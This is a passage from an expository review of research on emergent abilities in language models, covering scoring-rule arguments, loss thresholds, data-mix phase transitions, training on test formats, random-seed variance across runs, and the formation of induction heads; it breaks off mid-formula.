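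On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich forecast the rise that a standard S-shaped curve fitted to the same small models missed. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve did reasonably well but missed the acceleration, which Slice-and-Sandwich predicted. Wu and Lo plot these comparisons but give no error figures, so it is hard to say how much better their method is.

A stronger reason for caution is that the researchers picked the starting point of each jump by eye, from data that included the larger models, and then trained the method on everything below that point. A real forecaster would not know where that point was. The results also depend on the degree of the polynomial. A seventh-degree curve for easy questions or a fourth-degree one for hard questions forecast poorly, and the fifth-degree version also failed on MMLU when the compute limit was slightly lower. The work is a promising demonstration that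 a flat average can hide signs of a coming jump, but the method is not yet reliable enough to predict when the jump will come.

### Jumps that a change of scoring rule doesn't remove

Jason Wei, who led the paper that defined emergent abilities, answered the criticism in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that some jumps become smooth under another scoring rule, but he points to a BIG-bench task, transliterating text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, on which even the loss has a large kink. The p^L argument doesn't explain that kink, because the loss on the right answer involves no cutoff and doesn't multiply small errors into a near-zero score.

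He also reports BIG-bench tasks whose scores rise at the same point under several rules that give partial credit. This is weaker evidence, because scores under such rules can still change abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated two of these rules, BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, which compare a model's text with reference texts. Both scores fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly. BLEU normally looks for matching runs of up to four words, so a perfectly correct three-word answer can score zero.

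A continuous score doesn't remove every jump, and the clearest counterexamples may be in Wu and Lo's own plots. Under their continuous score, the results on Persian questions became smooth, as the scoring argument predicts, but the results on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply. The sharp rise on MMLU remained even when they used the plain probability of the right option. These curves average over models from many families with different training data, so they are not as clean as those of a single family.

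On Wei's other example tasks, performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply. If p rises steadily with size, so does p^L for any L, so exact match alone cannot explain the decline. On multiple-choice tasks, the decline could come from the wrong options gaining faster than the right one, as in Wu and Lo's arithmetic results.

Some critics had attributed the jumps to the way researchers draw the curves. The usual plots have a logarithmic scale for model size, which squeezes large differences in size into a small space. Wei replotted GPT-3's arithmetic results on a linear scale and found that the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still visible. He grants that accuracy would probably rise continuously if enough model sizes in between were tested, but argues that researchers still could not have predicted the rise from the flat part of the curve.

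### What happens when token errors are not independent

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not independent and that p^L is an approximation. The approximation can be poor. Suppose a model gets 90% of tokens right in 20-token answers. If the errors are independent, about 12% of its answers are completely right. If all the errors fall in the same tenth of the answers, 90% are completely right, and if every answer contains exactly two errors, none are.

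Tests that mix easy and hard questions depart from the formula in a similar way. If a model has p = 0.99 on half of the questions and p = 0.5 on the other half, its average p is 0.745, and the formula predicts an exact-match score of 0.745 to the power of 20, or 0.3%. The actual score is 41%, nearly all of it from the easy half. On a mixed test, the score therefore rises above zero much earlier than the formula predicts from the average p, and tends to rise more gradually. Hu and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each question to account for this.

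The mirage argument depends on token errors being roughly independent, so it fails when errors cluster. If a model gets each problem either right or almost entirely wrong, exact match closely follows the share of correct tokens, and a jump in one means a jump in the other. Errors seem to be roughly independent in the arithmetic tasks that Schaeffer's team used, since each additional digit reduced accuracy by a similar factor. The team did not show this for the other tasks on which people have reported jumps.

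Even where the formula holds, the loss per token may not fall along a single power law. If it did, the negative logarithm of exact-match accuracy would shrink by the same factor with every tenfold increase in model size. Hu and colleagues found some tasks that follow this rule and others on which the success rate accelerates beyond it. The accelerating curves are smooth, but no single power law fits them. The team concluded that multi-step scoring could not explain the acceleration and suggested that several mechanisms inside the network might be taking over from one another.

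GPT-3's improvement on three-digit addition seems to accelerate with model size. The negative logarithm of its accuracy fell from 6.5 at 125 million parameters to 4.7 at 6.7 billion, a drop of 28% over a 54-fold increase in size. It then fell to 2.5 with the next doubling and to 0.22 at 175 billion, an acceleration that a single power law can't produce.

The power law could still hold if the small models' few right answers were lucky guesses. The smallest model got only three of 2,000 right, and the 6.7-billion-parameter one got 18. But then the remaining points imply that a tenfold increase in size divides the loss on the digits by about nine, whereas it divides the size term of the overall loss by only 2.2. Always choosing the most probable digit, instead of sampling, could account for some of the difference, for the same reason that multiple-choice scores change abruptly. Either way, the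 larger models' arithmetic seems to have improved far faster than their general prediction of text, and exact match alone does not seem to have caused that.

### When only a complete answer is useful

Wei's main reply is that a test's scoring should fit its purpose. If someone asks a chatbot for 15 + 23, the only correct answer is 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit tells us little about whether the model can add, and the amount of credit would be arbitrary. Hu and colleagues raise a similar objection, that a smooth alternative score doesn't explain the sudden rise in the score people care about.

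Much real work is all-or-nothing in this way. One wrong token can stop a program from running, and a false step can ruin a proof. For a 20-token task, the second model in the table above would be useless, while the last would be right more often than not. This change in usefulness is real, even though the underlying improvement was gradual. Tests of AI agents can likewise give credit for each step or only for a finished task.

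Despite the word "mirage", the two sides agree that when p^L produces a jump, the model hasn't changed abruptly, though what people can do with it may have. They disagree more about prediction. If jumps are only an effect of scoring, we should be able to use a smooth measure on small models to predict when exact match will rise. Wei wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence for this, and some later results support his doubts. On a BIG-bench task about unscrambling words, Wu and Lo found that token edit distance improved early, then levelled off, and had little relation to exact match. Their continuous score for multiple choice, however, tracked accuracy closely.

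Other methods have since made some progress. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) further trained small models on the task itself to predict where performance would start to rise. On MMLU, it did this using models with up to 4.3 times less compute than the first model past that point. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K and only about 2 for two other tasks.

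## Size, data and the loss at which abilities appear

Most of the curves so far plot a score against model size or training compute, but neither determines how capable a model is. Chinchilla, for example, outscored Gopher, which was four times its size and used about the same training compute. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) therefore plots scores against pre-training loss, which reflects both model size and training data.

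### Equal loss, equal scores

Du's team trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models used the same corpus (four parts English to one part Chinese), tokenizer and architecture. The team tested them on twelve datasets, six in each language, ranging from general-knowledge questions to exams and maths word problems.

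On each task, the scores of the three large models fell on a single curve when plotted against loss. A small model that reached a given loss late in its run did about as well as a large model that reached it early. The 28 smaller models followed the same pattern. On most tasks, the large models' scores formed a separate curve for each model when plotted against compute.

Two models with the same average loss could still have had different strengths, because a test score depends on only the few tokens that make up the answers. The shared curves suggest that models of different sizes learn much the same things in much the same order when trained on the same text.

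Du and colleagues found a similar pattern in published results for Pythia and for LLaMA, Meta's family of openly released models. The one exception was the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, which, early in training, scored below smaller models with the same loss. Smoothing in the published plots might explain this.

### A threshold near 2.2

On eight of the twelve datasets, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese translation of GSM8K, and C-Eval (a set of Chinese exam questions). On these, all three large models stayed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. Du and colleagues therefore proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that models with higher pre-training loss lack and models with lower loss have.

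A threshold in loss implies a threshold in model size, which depends on the amount of training data. The table shows the model size and data needed to reach a loss of 2.2 under the Chinchilla formula, using the refitted constants given earlier. Those constants come from a different corpus and tokenizer, so the numbers are only illustrative.

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Training compute (operations) |
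|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | No amount is enough | n/a |
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.4 × 10²² |
| 6 billion | 110 billion | 3.9 × 10²¹ |
| 32 billion | 40 billion | 7.7 × 10²¹ |

The ability would appear between 6 and 32 billion parameters if researchers trained every model on 100 billion tokens, but between 0.8 and 1.5 billion parameters if they used 2 trillion tokens.

To check whether the scoring rule had produced the threshold, Du's team also rescored the MMLU and C-Eval checkpoints with two continuous metrics. The probability of the right option also began to rise only once the loss had fallen far enough, but the Brier score began improving earlier. This version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors over all four options, so lower is better. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75 without using any knowledge of the subject, and one that always puts 100% on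 option A scores 1.5. While their loss was above the threshold, the models scored no better than 0.75, so they could have achieved the early improvement just by spreading probability more evenly across the options.

The team used the same reasoning to answer the mirage paper, which found that jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy disappeared when performance was measured with the Brier score. They argued that only the largest LaMDA model scored better than assigning equal probability to every answer, and that the steady improvement among the smaller models was not evidence of the ability. This argument depends on an assumption about how the mirage paper normalised its scores.

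The evidence for the threshold is weaker than the number of models suggests. None of the 28 smaller models scored clearly above chance on the four tests, so the threshold of 2.2 is based on only three training runs. The tests also cover only two kinds of task, with two tests of exam questions and two of maths word problems. The team scored GSM8K only by exact match, which could by itself produce a flat stretch in the scores. There is therefore good evidence that the threshold survives a change of metric on multiple-choice exams, but the team didn't test this for maths.

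### When equal loss means different things

The loss threshold of 2.2 is meaningful only in Du's setup. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves fewer and harder predictions, which raises the loss per token even if the model is equally capable. Loss also depends on the kind of text. The flagship model in *K2-Horizon*, with 375 billion parameters, ended pre-training at a loss of about 0.98, but on a corpus rich in code and machine-written solutions, so this value can't be compared directly with Du's threshold. Du and colleagues suggest comparing models on a shared public text with a measure that corrects for the tokenizer. They also cite earlier work in which, among models pre-trained on different corpora, lower loss did not always mean better few-shot performance.

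Even within one run, a test score can change without a matching change in the training loss. When the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model was 20,000 steps into mid-training, its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, dropped by about 28 percentage points and its GSM8K score by about 15. The training loss showed no matching change, and both scores had recovered by the next test. The data mix had recently changed, so this doesn't contradict Du's result, which applies to a fixed corpus. The scores may have dropped because the model briefly answered in a form that the tests didn't accept.

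### Thresholds in how much a model stores

Changing the data mix can also create a jump. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, showed this with biographies of invented people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They mixed the biographies with educational web pages and trained models with the Pythia architecture, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To test a fact, they gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether the model completed it correctly.

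In earlier experiments, models trained only on such biographies stored about two bits of information per parameter, so their knowledge grew in proportion to their size. But when 320,000 biographies made up 10% to 40% of the training tokens in the mixture, small models remembered almost none of them. Above a certain model size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%. This size was smaller when biographies made up a larger share of the mixture.

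The biographies' share of the training data also had a threshold. A 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of its tokens, and 80% of them when the share was 40%. More training hardly helped below the threshold. A 70-million-parameter model trained 16 times as long with a 20% share still had near-zero accuracy after about 3,000 passes over each biography. The same transitions appeared in the loss on unseen text, so exact-match scoring didn't create them.

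Gu's team explains the jump as the best use of limited storage. Suppose a model can store M bits and uses m of them for web text. Its loss on web text falls as a power law in m, so each extra bit helps less than the one before. Each bit spent on biographies reduces the loss on them by a constant amount p, which depends on how often each fact appears, until the model has stored all H bits they contain. If the biographies' share of the data is r, the total loss is

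$$\text{Loss} = (1-r)\left(C + A\,m^{-\alpha}\right) + r\,p\,\bigl(H-(M-m)\bigr)$$

where C, A and α describe the web text. An extra bit is worth the same in either use when

$$m^{*} = \left(\frac{(1-r)\,A\,\alpha}{r\,p}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$$

A model that can store fewer than m* bits does best by ignoring the biographies completely. Once it has room for more, every additional bit goes to biographies until all of them are stored. The change doesn't show in the total loss curve, which has no kink at m* because a bit lowers the loss equally in either use at that point.

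The formula also implies that the frequency of the rarest fact a model learns falls as model size to the power of −(α + 1). The team estimated the magnitude of this exponent as 1.283 from the web-text loss, and measured it directly as 1.152. The theory therefore predicts that a model ten times larger learns facts about 19 times rarer, while the measured value gives about 14 times.

The most persuasive test was to remove some of the training data. In the 410-million-parameter model, Gu and colleagues kept a random quarter of the 1.28 million biographies without reducing their total share of the tokens, so each one appeared four times as often. Accuracy rose from near zero to 23.5%, close to the maximum possible with a quarter of the biographies. Keeping 56% of the biographies gave 39.8% accuracy, but keeping 62.5% brought accuracy back to near zero. The storage explanation predicts this pattern,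 which would be hard to explain if the model simply needed more data.

Similar thresholds appeared when models learned to calculate the slope of a line between two points, so the effect is not limited to stored facts. But the invented biographies are unusually uniform. Real facts differ in frequency and difficulty, and their thresholds fall at different model sizes, which can make the average over many facts smooth. Some evidence for this comes from three families of released models, in which larger models could answer questions about less popular Wikipedia subjects. The popularity needed fell roughly as a power law in model size.

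### Practice with the test's format

A model may also fail a test despite having the knowledge it requires, because it hasn't seen questions in that form. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test during training, such as adding question-and-answer data to pre-training or choosing a data mix by its benchmark scores. This differs from cheating by training on the test questions themselves.

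"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared 56 openly released base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, from before and after November 2023. Around then, developers began to report using knowledge of evaluation tasks when training their models. At equal training compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

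The team then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K it was about 600,000 maths problems. The older models improved most, and some that had scored at chance level made double-digit gains. Afterwards, the difference between old and new models was small and not statistically significant.

Two other experiments support this explanation. Fine-tuning only some of the older models produced a gap of about the same size, and fine-tuning all of them removed it. Newer models had shown no advantage on two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, but when the team rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models did better than the older ones. This suggests that their advantage comes more from skill with the format than from memorised test questions.

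Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that as models practised more on questions like those in MMLU, the sudden rise in accuracy gradually disappeared and improvement began at a much smaller scale. The apparent threshold therefore partly reflected the scale at which models trained on general text learned to handle such questions.

This probably explains more of the jump on some tests than on others. A model can't learn much about MMLU's many subjects from the 30 million tokens of other exam questions, so most of the gain there probably comes from familiarity with the format. The maths material contained about 200 million tokens of closely related problems, and models probably learned some mathematics from it as well as how to present an answer. For GSM8K, an earlier rise after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that the untuned model already had the skill.

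Du's results also suggest that format only partly explains why MMLU scores improve late. RACE, a reading test, also uses multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples, yet scores on it improved from the start. Du and colleagues attribute this to RACE being easier, since the answer to each question is in the passage provided.

### A data mix that may suit only small models

Developers usually choose data by testing mixes on small models, which works only if the best mix for small models is also the best for large ones. The K2 Team compared three mixes. The web-heavy mix had 36.8% web text and 4.1% instruction-style data, such as questions with worked answers. The instruction-heavy mix had 23.0% web text and 13.1% instruction-style data. The third mix emphasised maths.

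In actual runs with 1.5-billion-parameter models, the instruction-heavy mix had the best average over 13 benchmarks, at 40.5 against 36.6 for the web-heavy mix. The team predicted that the web-heavy mix would do best for a model of about 32 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, scoring 57.4 against 56.7 for the maths-heavy mix and 55.1 for the instruction-heavy mix.

The second ranking is a prediction. For each mix, the team trained 33 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, extrapolated their losses on several kinds of text, and converted the extrapolated losses into benchmark scores using a relationship fitted to other runs. The target model was about 20 times larger than the largest model in the fit and used about 340 times as many tokens. The result also depends on which texts the losses come from. The K2 Team trained its production models on the web-heavy mix, so its 32-billion-parameter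 model can't show how the other two mixes would have done.

Model size may not be the main cause of the predicted reversal. The web-heavy mix already leads in the prediction for a 3.6-billion-parameter model, which is little more than twice the size of the models in the actual runs but has far more training data. The K2 Team's explanation is that instruction-style and maths data help quickly and then stop helping, while web text keeps adding something new. If that is right, a small model trained for much longer might also do better with the web-heavy mix.

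### Large gains at a fixed size

The K2 Team also measured how much the flagship's scores changed after pre-training, while its size stayed fixed. The four stages of mid-training used more long documents, reasoning, code and examples of software agents at work than pre-training did. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and AIME is an American school mathematics competition.

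| After stage | Longest text (tokens) | Tokens in stage | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 1.09 trillion | 70.7% | 81.3% | 89.1% |
| 2 | 128,000 | 0.50 trillion | 78.0% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 512,000 | 0.12 trillion | 78.1% | 91.9% | 89.3% |
| 4 | 512,000 | 0.20 trillion | 84.9% | 92.5% | 89.5% |

With no change in the number of parameters, the GPQA Diamond score rose by 14.2 points and the AIME score by 11.2, while MMLU barely changed. The last stage alone added 6.8 points on GPQA Diamond, using about 1% of all the tokens the model had trained on.

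The cause is harder to identify, because the data, the amount of training and the length of the texts changed together. Stages 3 and 4 used the same maximum text length, so the gain in the last stage must come from the different data, the extra training or both. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes. Some of the gain may be the effect that Dominguez-Olmedo's team described, because reasoning and instruction data resemble the tasks in these tests.

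### What "scale" still measures

How well parameters, tokens and the choice of data can substitute for one another depends on the task. After all its mid-training, the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model scored 88.2% on AIME and 73.3% on GPQA Diamond. Both scores are higher than the flagship's after its first stage, although the flagship had a hundred times the parameters (about 23 billion of them used for any one token) and had used about four times the compute. On MMLU, which depends more on stored facts, the small model was more than 8 points behind. Better data seems to make up for a smaller model size more easily in mathematical reasoning than in factual knowledge, which fits Gu's finding that size limits how much a model can store.

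*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected scores from thousands of models, most of which had received further training after pre-training. For each amount of pre-training compute, it estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. Base models with more pre-training compute sometimes scored lower than those with less, but the top scores after further training rose with compute much more consistently.

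On four of six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, this upper limit barely changed between successive groups of models released up to March 2025. On hard mathematics problems it kept rising, so each new group could reach a higher score with the same compute. Base models were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics. Compute is therefore a better guide to what a model could achieve with good later training than to how it performs when pre-training ends.

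Even the stable limits may change. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model pre-trained with 10²⁴ operations can score up to 56% on MMLU-Pro, and they note that a new kind of training recipe could raise such a limit. The 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model scored 73% with roughly half that compute, including mid-training, though the two teams used different testing software, which may account for part of the difference. A claim that an ability appears at a certain number of parameters or operations holds only for a particular kind of data, and the data developers use keeps changing.

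## Chance differences between training runs

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can end with different abilities, even though the seed usually has little effect on the overall loss. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that the seed matters a great deal near a capability jump. There, some runs learn the skill and others don't, so the scores are bimodal (clustered around two separate values). Larger models learn the skill more often, and this success rate can rise gradually with size even when a plot with one run per size shows a leap.

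### How a gradual change can look like a leap

Suppose a failed run scores 2% on some test and a successful run scores 90%, and a larger model only makes success more likely.

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 11% | 2% |
| Second | 40% | 37% | 2% |
| Third | 60% | 55% | 90% |
| Largest | 90% | 81% | 90% |

The mean rises by 18 to 26 points with each increase in size. The most common score stays at 2% for the first two sizes and then jumps to 90% at the third, even though the success rate rises only from 40% to 60% between the second and third sizes.

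Researchers usually train one model per size. In this example, that gives them a 68% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 2% to 90%. The jump is most likely to fall between the second and third sizes, but more than half the time it comes one size earlier or later. In another 28% of cases, a larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded, so the curve drops.

Averaging a few runs still gives an imprecise estimate. At a 40% success rate, the average of five runs would typically miss the true mean by about 19 percentage points, and the average of 200 runs by about 3.

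### Counting and adding beyond the training lengths

Zhao's team measured success rates directly by training small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, from hundreds of different seeds. They varied the number of layers and, separately, the number of attention heads in each layer. Attention heads are the components that determine which earlier tokens the network draws information from.

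In the counting task, the models wrote out consecutive numbers. They were trained on sequences up to length 30 and tested at length 60. In the addition task, they were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40. The addition problems included markers for the position of each digit, and the models wrote their answers from the last digit to the first, which earlier work had found makes longer sums learnable. Both tests require a procedure that works beyond the lengths seen in training. Single-layer counting models were almost perfect at the training length, but all failed at length 60.

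At many sizes, the addition models formed two groups, one with accuracy near zero and one with high accuracy. With more layers or heads, more runs reached high accuracy. The most common accuracy rose abruptly at a certain size, while the mean rose more evenly. The team counted every run above 20% accuracy as a success. Both the share of successes and their average score rose gradually, except for a sudden change between two and three layers.

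On the counting task, the team used BIG-bench's breakthroughness and linearity scores to pick the seeds with the most sudden and the steadiest improvement across model sizes. One curve has a sharp jump and the other is close to a straight line, even though the data and settings were identical. A search through hundreds of curves will find extremes, and using the same seed at two model sizes doesn't make the starting parameters similar. Still, a researcher with one run per size could have obtained either curve, and so could have concluded either that the improvement was sudden or that it was steady.

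Runs might split into two groups because two different rules can fit the same training data, and chance can determine which one a model learns. In one grammar task, models learned to turn statements into questions, so that "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules fit all the training questions: move the first auxiliary verb, or move the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first rule wrongly produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" A model that follows the first rule gets almost every such sentence wrong, while one that follows the second gets almost every one right.

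These are all toy tasks, and the counting and addition models had at most tens of millions of parameters. The tests also differ from the training data by design, and earlier studies had found that runs vary much more on such tests than on familiar material. The results are good evidence that chance can produce a jump, but they don't show how many of the reported jumps in large models arose this way.

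### Relearning a multiple-choice exam

Pre-training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of openly released language models. In the versions with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, they replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer, which scores the possible next tokens, with random numbers. They then trained the whole model further on mixes of news text and MMLU training questions, repeating the process 80 times for each mix with different random numbers.

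| Parameters | MMLU share of training data | Result across 80 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| 0.5 billion | Above 20% | All runs around 25% or above |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | All runs around 25% or above |

A score near 0%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, means that a model is failing to give a valid option. The runs therefore split mostly by whether the model had relearned the answer format. This fits the finding by Dominguez-Olmedo's team that practice with the format removes much of the jump on MMLU. Even the successful runs scored below the untouched 0.5-billion-parameter model's 39.5%, so they had recovered only part of the original ability.

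The evidence for two groups is less consistent in the larger model. In one analysis with 20 runs per mix, its scores rose gradually from 0% as the MMLU share increased from 0.01% to 0.5%, because the models gave valid answers to only some questions. Elsewhere, the paper reports the same two groups as in the smaller model.

All the runs at a given size also began with the same trained lower layers, so the experiment measures how much chance affects relearning the last part of a model. Full pre-training runs could be either more or less variable.

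### Testing the split with continuous scores

Exact-match scoring alone could make some runs look like a separate group of failures, because p^L, where p is token accuracy and L is answer length in tokens, is close to zero for most values of p. If the token accuracies of many runs were spread evenly from 50% to 99%, about half the runs would score below 0.3% on 20-token answers.

Zhao's team therefore rescored the addition models with a continuous measure. For each correct answer, they took the loss on the token to which the model gave the lowest probability, then averaged these losses over all the answers. The runs still formed two groups, which were easiest to see at sizes where failures and successes were about equally common.

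The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models trained with 10% MMLU data also remained split when the team measured loss instead of accuracy. Hartigan's dip test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and the closest single-peaked one, gave a p-value below 0.001. If the results came from a single-peaked distribution, a gap this large would appear less than once in a thousand times. Neither a pass mark nor bad luck in sampling explains this split well.

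### Minimum capacity

Below a certain model size, no seed succeeds at a given task. Zhao and colleagues call the smallest size at which success is possible the task's minimum capacity. To find it, they measured the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of scores at each size and that of the largest model. This distance reflects how many scores would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

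For addition, this distance fell sharply at three layers (with eight heads each) or at two heads per layer (with six layers). A group of high-scoring runs appeared abruptly at these sizes, with no intermediate size at which every run did slightly better. Most runs at these sizes still failed, and the most common score jumped only in larger models.

A single run is therefore an unreliable way to find the smallest model size that can learn an ability. If one run in ten succeeds at that size, a researcher who trains one model will miss the ability nine times out of ten, and would need 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. With one run per size, the jump tends to appear at a size where success is likely, which can be well above the smallest size that works. In a summary for general readers, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* warns against trusting a single model to show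 what a given size can do.

Minimum capacity depends on the shape of the network as well as its parameter count. One-layer models trained to count failed at length 60 however wide they were, so two models with the same number of parameters could differ in whether they can learn the skill.

### What this changes in the dispute over emergence

These findings challenge the idea that an ability appears at a particular scale because smaller models can't learn it. When Wei and colleagues called an ability absent from smaller models, they had usually seen only one run per size, and a model of the same size trained with another seed might have learned it. But the findings still support part of their view, since every run fails below a certain size, and above it an individual model usually either has the skill or lacks it.

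The results also show that a curve can jump even when the score is continuous, contrary to the expectation that such a score would make it smooth. Two runs of the same size can differ sharply on a continuous score, so a curve with one run per size can still jump. The success rate does change smoothly with size, but measuring it takes many runs. To predict a model's score near a jump, a forecaster would need to estimate both its chance of success and how well a successful run would do.

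Chance can make average scores fall as models grow. On the counting task, mean accuracy across all runs fell over part of the range of model sizes, but mean accuracy among successful runs did not. For example, if the share of successful runs drops from 60% to 40% while their average score rises from 80% to 90%, and failed runs score 2%, the overall mean falls from 49% to 37%. This might explain why performance on some benchmarks gets worse before it improves, but Zhao's team demonstrated it only for counting.

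### Language models trained from scratch

The best support from full pre-training runs comes from the small Pythia models, each size of which was trained ten times with different seeds. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models could continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten runs learned to do this at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, but some runs of the smaller models did not learn to do this during training. The successful runs learned at very different times, so some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more training.

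On ordinary benchmarks, the same family of runs looks much more uniform. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 runs with 14 to 410 million parameters and found that accuracy at each size was generally consistent across seeds. The only two outliers were 410-million-parameter runs with loss spikes. Several of the harder benchmarks could not have revealed a split, because every model scored at chance. Models with similar average scores often gave different answers to individual questions. Agreement between two seeds was typically about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

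The two sets of results are compatible if a run's luck on one question is mostly unrelated to its luck on another. Suppose each of 1,000 questions needs its own skill, and a run has an independent 40% chance of learning each one. The total score would typically vary by about 1.5 percentage points between runs. But if all the questions depend on one skill, such as giving a valid option, runs can split into those that fail the whole benchmark and those that succeed. Bimodal scores are more likely on narrow tests, or on broad ones with a shared requirement, than on most benchmark averages.

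The most relevant experiment on larger models stopped too early to show how much their MMLU scores vary once they do better than chance. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the starting parameters. The models averaged 25.9% on MMLU, with a standard deviation of about half a point, but they were still guessing, which gives about 25% on a test with four options. They already had some of the knowledge, because they averaged 37.5% when they had to choose between the full texts of the answers instead of the letters A to D.

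Madaan's team also trained a single 13-billion-parameter model for longer. On the standard MMLU format, its accuracy and its score on a continuous metric both jumped after about 800 billion tokens. Ten such runs with different random seeds could test whether their scores diverge around the jump. By the 6ND rule (six operations per parameter per token), training all ten to 800 billion tokens would take about 6 × 10²³ operations, about twice the compute used for GPT-3.

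Other studies with repeated runs are too small to show whether the results form two groups or one broad group. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and that much of this variation remained when the data order was fixed.

*Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) trained most of its models, which had up to 3.1 billion parameters, with three seeds, and describes such repetition as uncommon in comparisons at that scale. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) ran most of its configurations once, because its 3-billion-parameter experiments alone used about 1.07 trillion tokens. It repeated its most important comparison with three seeds, and the effect on every category of task kept the same direction. Three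 seeds are a useful check on an average effect, but if one run in ten fails to learn a skill, there is a 73% chance that none of the three runs will show the failure.

Nobody has published a study that trains models as large as the biggest commercial ones with many different random seeds. Training GPT-3 200 times would take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and today's largest models need far more compute per run than GPT-3 did. Since success becomes more reliable with size, these models may consistently learn the skills that small models learn in only some runs. They could still differ by chance on harder skills that are only just within their reach, but a single run can't show whether they do.

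## What changes inside the network when an ability appears

Some small Pythia models learn to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, and others of the same size never do. To see why, researchers can compare checkpoints saved just before and just after a model learns. For several simple skills, the main change is in the attention heads.

### How an induction head works

A transformer processes text in layers, each with several attention heads. At every position, a head computes a key, which encodes what that position contains, and a query, which encodes what to look for. The head then draws information from the earlier positions whose keys best match the current query. The weights it gives to those positions are its attention pattern.

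Take the text "cup ox nine cup". If the sequence is repeating, the next word should be "ox". A network can work this out with two heads in different layers. The first head adds to each position a record of the token before it:

| Position | Token | Record of the preceding token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cup | none |
| 2 | ox | cup |
| 3 | nine | ox |
| 4 | cup | nine |

At position 4, the second head, called the induction head, searches earlier positions for a record that matches the current token, "cup", and finds one at position 2. It then raises the logit of the token at that position, "ox". A logit is a raw score that the model converts into a probability.

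The procedure works for any tokens, including random ones that never appeared together in training, so it doesn't rely on memorised word pairs. In a standard transformer it needs at least two layers, because the second head uses the first one's output.

### Sudden formation during training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters through training. To measure how much a model gained from context, they compared its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. At first, the loss on the later token was less than 0.15 nats lower. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the difference grew to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token a probability 49% higher at the later position, compared with at most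 16% higher before the change.

Induction heads formed in the same window. The change affected so many tokens that it left a small bump in the overall loss curve, whereas most skills are too rare to leave one. The effect also showed in single tokens from the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. Predictions of the last part of "Dursleys" improved greatly, since the name had appeared before. Predictions of "Potter" after "Mrs" got worse, as expected from a copying rule, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

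Matching timing doesn't prove that the heads caused the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key at position j with the key at the position before it:

$$k'_j = \lambda k_j + (1-\lambda)\,k_{j-1}$$

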